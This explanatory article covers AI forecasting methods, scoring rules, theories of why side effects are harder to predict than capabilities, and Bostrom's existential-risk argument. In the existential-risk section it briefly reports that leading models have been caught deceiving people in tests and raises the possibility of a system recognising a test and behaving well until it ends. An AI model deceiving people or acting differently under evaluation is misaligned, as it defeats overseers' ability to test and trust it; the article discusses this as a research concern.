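# Forecasting AI progress together with its safety and side effects

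## What AI forecasts predict, and what counts as a side effect

AI forecasting is the practice of making predictions about artificial intelligence that later events can confirm or refute. Researchers, companies, governments and hobbyists all do it, some to plan work on safety, some to set policy or invest money, some for sport. Most of them make capability forecasts: predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Fewer make impact forecasts, which concern what the use of AI will do to people, institutions or the environment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, came to much the same judgement after reviewing the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked it.)

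An AI forecast can predict when a capability will first exist, when it will spread into products and workplaces, or when it will measurably affect things like productivity or jobs. Forecasters often fail to distinguish these three moments. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 can both be right. The time between these moments varies widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

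### Ways of forecasting AI

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, which work from data, and judgmental ones, which collect opinions. Written scenarios belong to neither group.

Trend extrapolation is the most common statistical method. The forecaster picks something measurable, fits a curve to its past values and extends the curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite chess as a success. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best-known trend line today comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and calculates the task length, measured by how long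 people take, at which the system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end.

Much depends on how AI progress is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's own staff now find capabilities harder to measure. Their update included longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom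 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Another objection to extrapolation is that it only works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reprints a 2016 table of important AI abilities that omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, he prefers to reason from first principles, with the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He assumes that the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's lies somewhere between what developers have already used (10^26 to 10^30 arithmetic operations) and 10^45, with every factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen or more factors of ten, which gives a chance of around 20%. He halves this because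 the model may be wrong, and the result depends almost entirely on his assumptions.

Expert surveys ask many researchers the same questions and report the spread of answers. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median date was 2060. But when the survey's organisers asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median date was 2116. A standing panel such as LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, questions the same experts repeatedly to show how their views change, though wording can still affect their answers.

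In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. People whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate are called superforecasters. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Both methods have done well on clearly defined questions that are settled soon. Neither has much of a record on questions that take decades to settle, and traders have little reason to tie up money for that long.

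A scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows AI companies as they hand more and more of their research to AI systems. A scenario can show how one development leads to another, which separate probabilities do not, but it seldom comes with a rule for deciding whether it came true. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reality was falling behind *AI 2027*, because the length of task that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly since June than the scenario implied. The same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events were several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. They relied on different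 measures, and nobody had settled in advance which one to use to judge the scenario.

### Resolving and scoring a forecast

Tournaments and markets avoid that kind of dispute with a resolution criterion: a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. A much-watched example is on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of its users. In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, forecasters give a date for the first single system that can do all of the following:

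- reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
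- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote. In 2025, under this new title, the question had a median forecast of November 2027 from 1,516 forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and June 2032.

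A precise rule for settling a forecast can be too narrow. Those forecasters were predicting success on four tests, one of them an old video game, but a system could transform office work without passing all four. Outsiders may also be unable to check how many SAT papers were in a developer's training data. A looser rule can leave too much to judgment. The outcome of the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts". One would-be trader declined to bet, saying such experts are biased, and asked for a test that a system either passes or fails.

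The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability once a question has resolved. For a yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The software tutorial *Brier Score* uses a scale from 0 to 1. The original scale ran from 0 to 2 because *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

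Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed, and his formula achieves this. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Someone who believes 80% and says 80% can expect a score of 0.16. Saying 100% to look decisive raises that to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

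A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have got a worse score of 0.42, so the forecasts showed skill. That 30% is a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. Weather forecasters can take base rates from long records, but most effects of AI on society have only a short record or none.

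A single result also can't show whether an 80% forecast was good, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. You need many resolved forecasts to judge that. Among 85 that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the probability of rain at 80% or more, so the forecaster was overconfident.

### Capability, safety progress, harm and benefit

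An AI forecast can be about a capability, safety progress (measured improvement in how reliably AI systems avoid causing harm), harm, or benefit. The questions below are invented examples about a fictional chatbot that a company sells to secondary schools to help pupils with algebra. Each question has a deadline of 30 June 2028.

| Target | Question | What it takes to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will the chatbot score at least 90% on a new algebra exam that the examiners have kept secret? | One sitting of the exam and a marking key |
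| Safety progress | Will it reply harmfully to fewer than 1% of 1,000 test messages from pupils in distress, down from 4% in 2026? | The same kind of messages both times, and counsellors who judge by the same standard |
| Harm | Will pupils who have had the chatbot for a year give up at least 20% sooner on hard problems that they face without it? | Two comparable groups of pupils, a year's wait, and an agreed measure of giving up |
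| Benefit | Will the weakest pupils gain at least five marks more in schools with the chatbot than in schools without it? | Comparable schools, a common exam, and enough pupils to tell five marks from chance |

The capability question is by far the easiest to resolve, because an examiner can test the chatbot in an afternoon without needing anything else. The safety question is harder because people have to judge the replies, and because the company may train the chatbot on messages like those in the test, which would improve the score more than the behaviour. The questions about harm and benefit require a study of what would have happened to the pupils without the chatbot, ideally one that uses a lottery to decide which schools get it first, and somebody has to fund that study before the deadline.

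An easier way to ask about harm is to count AI incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system is said to have caused, or nearly caused, harm. The question "Will newspapers report at least ten cases in which the chatbot gave a pupil dangerous advice?" would resolve quickly. But the answer depends on how many reporters are looking for such cases, and the count would miss a slow loss of persistence across thousands of pupils.

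Total harm can also rise while a chatbot becomes safer per message. Suppose the share of harmful replies falls from 4% to 1% while messages from distressed pupils rise from one million to ten million a year. Harmful replies would then rise from 40,000 to 100,000 a year. Forecasting that total requires predicting how much the chatbot will be used as well as how safe its replies will be. A conditional forecast can separate the two by giving a probability on the assumption that something else happens first, such as the probability of harm if half the country's schools buy the chatbot. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason: they show a decision-maker what difference a choice would make.

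Any error in a capability forecast also carries over into the impact forecasts based on it. Erdil's example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect some 20% of tasks, automation is profitable for 23% of those, and costs on the automated tasks fall by about 15%, which comes to roughly 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for AI somewhat better than what existed at the time, but he objects that ten years of progress will enable AI to do tasks outside the 20%. If he is right, the forecast could be far too low even if its economic reasoning is sound.

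### Side effects, unintended and unanticipated

A side effect is any effect, good or bad, of building or using AI that its makers did not aim for. The term is familiar from medicine, where it also covers both kinds of effect. For example, people take aspirin for pain, but it also thins the blood, which is dangerous for some patients and protects others from heart attacks.

The medical case also shows how "unintended" differs from "unanticipated". A doctor who prescribes a drug with a known risk of nausea does not intend the nausea, but expects it in some patients and thinks the benefit is worth it. An unanticipated consequence is one that the people who acted did not foresee. Such consequences are always unintended, but many unintended consequences are foreseen, including the side effects listed on a drug's label. The sociologist Robert K. Merton used "unanticipated" when he wrote in 1936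 about why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Social scientists have since largely switched to "unintended", which makes it easy to assume that people did not foresee a consequence when they may have chosen to accept it.

The chatbot's makers intend it to improve pupils' marks. They probably expect some pupils to copy its answers into their homework, though they don't intend this, and if they sell it anyway, they have accepted that side effect. The chatbot might also lead parents to stop paying university students for private lessons, and fewer of those students might then become teachers because they never tried teaching. The makers may well not have foreseen that, though a head teacher might have. Calling an effect "unanticipated" always requires saying who did not anticipate it, because an effect that surprises a company's engineers may be familiar to the people who work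 with its customers.

The claim that side effects of AI are rarely predicted can therefore mean at least three things.

It can mean that nobody imagined the effect. This is the hardest version to establish, because a search of old documents can show only that the idea is missing from those documents. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets also can't include a question about such an effect, because nobody can write a resolution criterion for something no one has thought of.

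An effect can be called "predicted" when people imagined it but gave it no probability or date. For example, a teachers' union might warn that chatbots "could undermine persistence". The warning is useful, but it can't be scored with Brier's formula without a probability, and it can never quite turn out wrong. Anyone who later counts it as a successful prediction should also count all the equally vague warnings that came to nothing.

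Or it can mean that someone predicted the effect clearly enough for others to act on it, and those in charge ignored the prediction. In that case, a better forecast might have changed nothing. Any remedy would involve who must listen to forecasts and what consequences they face if they don't.

Evidence for one of these readings may count against another. An early written warning shows that someone imagined a harm, but not that anyone thought it likely. Forecasters in a survey may leave out harms because the organisers didn't ask about them. If a company's own files contain a dated estimate of the damage, "rarely predicted" is the wrong description of what went wrong, at least in that case.

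## Theories of why consequences are harder to predict than capabilities

Long before AI existed, social scientists proposed theories of why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. These theories are useful here only if they also explain why consequences should be harder to predict than capabilities, and only if evidence could count against them.

### Merton's five causes

Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gives five causes: ignorance, error, the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values and self-defeating prediction. He had reforms and social movements in mind, but each cause has a counterpart in AI.

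Ignorance means that people lack the knowledge they need to predict the result. Merton pointed out that remaining ignorant can be sensible, because learning more takes time that people need for other purposes. For example, a company can't watch every kind of pupil use its algebra chatbot for a year before selling it. If ignorance is the main cause of surprises, developers who run longer trials before release should meet fewer of them afterwards.

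Error means that people have the relevant facts but reason badly from them. Merton thought people often assume that what worked before will work again, even when circumstances have changed. For example, a team that made its last model safer with a list of banned words may give the next model a longer list, even though that model can write a cruel message without using any banned words. You could test this explanation by asking careful outsiders to make a forecast from the same facts before release. If they make the same wrong forecast as the team, the cause was probably missing facts rather than bad reasoning.

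Merton used "immediacy of interest" to mean wanting the intended result so much that one doesn't consider any other. A developer hurrying to release a coding assistant before a rival does may never ask how junior programmers will learn their trade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a different problem, indifference, in which companies foresee the harm and proceed anyway. Its example is the tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes for decades after learning from their own research that smoking causes cancer. Interviews and internal documents can help distinguish the two. Immediacy would be a poor explanation if university researchers with no deadline and no rivals overlooked the same effects.

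People may also act because their values require it, regardless of the consequences. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth made them less frugal. Someone committed to open science might publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without estimating how many people will use it for fraud. They have little reason to make an estimate if it wouldn't change their decision. This explanation fails if people with the same values publish less after seeing a credible estimate of the damage.

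A self-defeating prediction fails because people hear it and react. Suppose researchers forecast that criminals will use cloned voices to empty thousands of bank accounts next year, and in response, banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. The thefts don't happen, and the forecast looks wrong.

A forecaster can sometimes account for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a harm has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and people take more precautions when the published probability p is higher, so that the true chance becomes 0.6 × (1 − p). Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 24%. Publishing 37.5% gives a correct forecast, because 0.6 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.375. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast can exist when a small change in the forecast produces only a small change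 in the reaction. An all-or-nothing reaction can make a correct forecast impossible. If a government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and its action cuts the chance to 10%, then publishing 60% makes the true chance 10%, while publishing 10% leaves it at 60%. Evidence that published warnings rarely change people's behavior would count against this explanation.

Ignorance and error also spoil capability forecasts, so they can't explain the difference on their own. Immediacy of interest is a better explanation, because developers pay attention to the capabilities they are trying to produce. Forecasts also affect behavior differently, because people try to prevent harms they expect, while engineers may try to achieve capabilities they expect. Chip makers used Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, as a planning target, which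 helped it come true.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change in its early stages, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

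Before the algebra chatbot goes on sale, its makers could take an afternoon to remove the button that shows complete solutions, but they have no evidence that the button will make pupils stop practising. Five years later they may have that evidence, but by then teachers have planned their homework around the button and the makers' revenue depends on it. The makers can measure the chatbot's algebra before it has any users, but its effect on users doesn't exist until people use it. The dilemma therefore explains why consequences should be harder to predict than capabilities. Slow lawmaking makes matters worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this difficulty, which is usually called the "pacing problem".

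Collingridge would be wrong about a technology if people could foresee its harms early or still change it easily later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds many such cases in environmental and safety regulation. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For instance, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and scientists already know what many exhaust gases do. The most contentious environmental cases arose when scientists discovered a new way for harm to happen, sometimes from materials long in use, such as chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The article concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

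Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but the article counts it as a success. Engineers couldn't calculate the risk of rare accidents well, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that they needed several layers of protection. The article attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to Chernobyl, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. It also acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare.

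These successes give only limited reason to expect similar success with AI. The article lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many methods and uses, and the harm depends heavily on what people choose to do. Still, some AI harms happen in familiar ways. A data centre uses electricity as any other large building does, and a forged invoice is fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the article is right, forecasters should predict electricity use and invoice fraud better than, say, how confiding in chatbots affects teenagers' friendships.

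Collingridge also thought people could respond to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite it and seldom engage with his remedies. He wanted people to choose technologies that would let them correct their mistakes. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and when that cost was unknown he preferred options with low fixed costs. A school that rents the chatbot by the month has a lower control cost than one that has dismissed its mathematics teachers. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expect demand to grow and build power stations just in case, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand grows as forecast. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling note that he didn't explain how to identify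 them beforehand, which requires some forecast of the effects.

Later writers disagree about when to act. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to the dilemma: keeping rules flexible enough to change as evidence arrives, or trying to predict possible futures as early as possible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that waiting for better evidence can make action too late to work, because some harms spread too fast. But *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that early rules can set a system on a path that is hard to correct with later ones, so lawmakers should plan from the start to revise or withdraw the early rules.

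*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining its cause. Part of the cause may be that a forecast of harm depends on several other forecasts, each with its own error.

### How uncertainty multiplies

A forecast of how many exam marks pupils will lose because a chatbot does their homework requires estimates of the chatbot's capability, its adoption, the harm per user and society's response. The numbers below are invented. A "factor" of 3 means that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between a third of the middle estimate and three times it.

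| Step | Middle estimate | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: pupils whose homework the chatbot can do | 1,000,000 | 2 | 500,000 to 2,000,000 |
| Adoption: share of them who let it | 20% | 3 | 7% to 60% |
| Harm per user: marks each of them loses | 2 | 10 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Response: share of the loss that remains after teachers adapt | 30% | 3 | 10% to 90% |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 120,000 lost marks. Multiplying the factors gives 180, but that range is much too wide, because all four estimates would have to be far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel.

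To work out by how much, assume that each quantity is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying quantities is the same as adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, the squares of their spreads add too. The combined factor is therefore

exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 3)²] = exp √(0.48 + 1.21 + 5.30 + 1.21) = exp(2.86) ≈ 17.5.

The 90% range for the total runs from about 7,000 marks to 2.1 million. The average outcome is roughly 550,000 marks, about 4.5 times the middle estimate, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. Anyone who plans for the middle estimate will be underprepared on average.

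Harm per user accounts for about 65% of the sum under the square root (5.30 of 8.20). A perfect capability forecast would reduce the combined factor only from 17.5 to 16.1. Narrowing the factor for harm per user from 10 to 5 would reduce the combined factor to 10.4. If real cases resemble this one, someone forecasting harm gains much more from studying a few hundred users than from refining a trend line of benchmark scores.

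The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. Each correlated pair of steps adds twice the correlation times the product of the two logarithms to the sum. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the forecaster is optimistic about every step, the combined factor would rise to about 66. With perfect correlation it would reach the full 180. A negative correlation would reduce it. Teachers will probably respond more strongly if pupils are losing 20 marks each than if they are losing a fifth of a mark, so the share of the harm that remains is probably smaller when the harm per user is larger. A correlation of −0.5 between those two steps would reduce the combined factor to about 11.

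This explanation would fail if scored forecasts of total harm turned out to be as accurate as capability forecasts. That could happen if forecasters can predict the total without predicting each step that leads to it. Motor insurers, for example, can predict next year's crashes from previous years' totals without modelling how each driver behaves. Forecasters should be able to do the same for an AI harm with a steady base rate, but few AI harms have one yet.

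### Predictable loss, unpredictable uses

Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's general performance is predictable but its specific abilities and uses are not. They measured general performance by training loss, which records how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

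Specific abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. How people will use a language model is even harder to predict, because they can type anything into it. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues had a language model predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had built it for.

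Later work has weakened the claim about abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps come from the scoring method. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a leap. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly.

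Some developers have also predicted specific abilities. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But the report also includes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen found that average performance across tasks was easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for average performance on a collection of hard tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, found that performance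 on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time.

Specific abilities are therefore harder to predict than loss, but easier than the arithmetic example suggested. None of this later work tested whether developers can predict what people will do with a model, which matters more for side effects. The claim that uses are hard to predict would be weakened if, before release, developers listed the main uses they expected and later records of real conversations matched the list.

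### Cascades between systems

Companies usually connect a model to databases, filters and other companies' software, and a fault or mistaken judgment in one part can change what the others do. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade and illustrate it with an imaginary mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies all this as a mental health crisis, so the chatbot's language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a passing moment of stress, even though each part may have worked roughly as its makers intended.

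Testing the parts separately would probably miss this, and testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, without counting different settings. Usually nobody can see the whole chain, because each firm sees only the parts it manages. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* makes a similar argument about moral responsibility, that people may fail to prevent a harm, even if they all mean well, because no single person has the knowledge to act on.

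Cascades can also make harm spread quickly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of flaws in an automated share-trading tool that many firms use. Any remedy has to work across all those firms at once, and human checks may be too slow.

Failures that cascade from one component to another help explain why consequences are harder to predict than capabilities, since developers usually measure a capability on one model under controlled conditions. But Neumann and Singh's chatbot is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. If tests of separate components usually predicted how the finished system behaved, cascades would matter much less than Neumann and Singh suggest. Engineers in other fields limit the problem by keeping components apart, so that a failure in one can't reach the rest.

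### Externalities

The people best placed to look for a harm may not be the ones who suffer it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to optimisation, the search for the best option according to some formula. In its hypothetical example, a company gives employees time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue. The formula counts only waiting time, so the queue gets shorter but employees lose the casual conversations that helped them work together.

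Nokhiz and colleagues propose adding the missing effects to the formula. In simplified notation, the cost of an option x becomes

f(x) = C(x) + γH(x) − δB(x),

where C is the cost by the decision-makers' own goals, H and B are the harms and benefits to others, and γ and δ are the weights that the decision-makers give them. A company that ignores outsiders has in effect set both weights to zero.

This also explains why the forecast may not exist. When γ is zero, a better estimate of H can't change the company's choice, so the company has no reason to pay for one. The people who would benefit from the estimate often can't examine the system, and each may lose too little to fund a study. If a million pupils each lose £5 worth of learning, a £200,000 study could be well worth the money, but no family will commission it alone. A regulator can make the company care about the harm by taxing it,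 but needs an estimate of H to set the tax.

Developers have more reason to measure capabilities than harms, because they can use capability results to sell their products. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same imbalance across technologies, in which the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over many. Even when someone does estimate the harm, the estimate can be biased. The paper discusses work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on natural resources such as fisheries. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, and fleets take too much.

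If externalities are a large part of the problem, companies that must pay for the damage they cause should look for it harder and foresee more of it. A reasonable test would compare similar products under strict and lenient liability laws. If companies under the strict laws looked harder but foresaw no more damage, the obstacle would be the difficulty of forecasting rather than a lack of incentive.

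### Hindsight and successful warnings

These explanations all try to account for poor foresight, but it is hard to tell from the record how poor it has been, because hindsight makes past side effects look more predictable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those told that the British had won gave it, on average, more than one in two.

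Knowing the outcome of a decision also changes how people assign blame for it. In an experiment in Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Among those told that a flood had happened, a majority thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

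AI forecasters who review their own mistakes find it hard to tell what they could have foreseen. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, suggests that its writer could have predicted that a product like ChatGPT would make the public take AI risk more seriously, and that companies would connect their systems to the internet for profit, but acknowledges that this might be hindsight bias. One commenter pointed to a 2015 publication and a 2018 book chapter that had discussed the financial pressure to deploy increasingly capable systems. Another had bought the book but never noticed the chapter. Dated publications are better evidence than memory, provided that whoever searches for them also counts failed predictions.

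Successful warnings have the opposite effect and make foresight look worse than it was. Suppose an industry faces ten dangers, its forecasters predict six of them, and their warnings prevent four. Six harms then occur, and the forecasters had predicted two of them. A historian who studies only the harms that occurred will conclude that forecasters predicted a third of them, when they had predicted 60% of the dangers.

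Comparing places that heeded a warning with places that ignored it can recover some of the lost evidence, but people also react to danger without official instructions. The same forum writer overestimated how much Covid lockdowns would change the pandemic's course, because people who read about crowded hospitals avoided one another anyway. A well-understood mechanism gives better evidence. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, and governments later restricted the chemicals. Atmospheric scientists know the chemistry well enough to calculate how much ozone the world would have lost otherwise. Nobody can yet calculate how a school that heeded a warning about chatbots and kept its old homework would have fared if it had ignored the warning.

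## Arguments from existential risk for predicting harm in advance

Most governments acted late on chlorofluorocarbons, but the ozone layer is slowly recovering. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a late response might not be possible. Some philosophers conclude that people must predict such harms in advance, and they count advanced AI among the likely causes.

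### The no-second-chance argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In outline:

1. Societies usually learn to manage a danger after it has harmed people.
2. An existential catastrophe gives nobody a chance to learn from it and do better next time.
3. Precautions against an existential catastrophe must therefore rest on foresight, and they must work well enough the first time.

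Bostrom supports the claim about learning with dangers such as car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics, which have happened so often that people have adjusted their habits to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are much less alarmed about AI than Bostrom, give a more recent example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast.

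Societies don't automatically learn from harm, though. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Even with cars, people took decades to hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Societies learn well from harms they can see and trace to a cause, but many side effects of AI may be hard to see or trace.

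If an existential catastrophe kills everyone, then by definition nobody can learn from it. But Bostrom also counts as existential some catastrophes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a worldwide regime with such good surveillance that nobody can overthrow it. People living under that regime might understand exactly what went wrong but be unable to use the lesson.

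People might also learn from smaller versions of the same disaster. Bostrom accepts this for asteroids, because small impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. AI may be an intermediate case. Researchers have already caught leading models deceiving people in tests, and they can study why. What they learn will help with more capable systems if those systems fail in similar ways, but much less if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

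Other critics doubt that humanity is so fragile. An essay from the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, argues that people lack the power to build a weapon that kills everyone and can recover from their mistakes in science and engineering. Another objection published by the IEET is that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That may well be right, but Bostrom's argument requires only that extinction be likely enough to be worth preventing. Past recoveries are also weak evidence about technologies nobody has built yet.

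*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom's definition sets the bar too high because it classes disasters that cause mass suffering as less serious if humanity survives them. Bostrom defends his priorities with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives no weight to future generations can reject this ranking and still accept that extinction leaves no one to learn from it.

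The conclusion about foresight is the weakest step in Bostrom's argument. If trial and error can't work, good forecasts of existential harm would be extremely valuable, but it doesn't follow that anyone can make them. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. In his later paper, he adds that few institutions are rational enough to get precautions right the first time, and that leaders could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thinks clumsy attempts at foresight could easily increase existential risk.

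Bostrom does explain why a reassuring forecast may not be reassuring enough. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that the disaster would have a 10% chance of happening if it did. The overall chance is

(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. The same reasoning also applies to alarming forecasts. If an analysis puts the chance of disaster at 50%, allowing for mistakes will often lower it.

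### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

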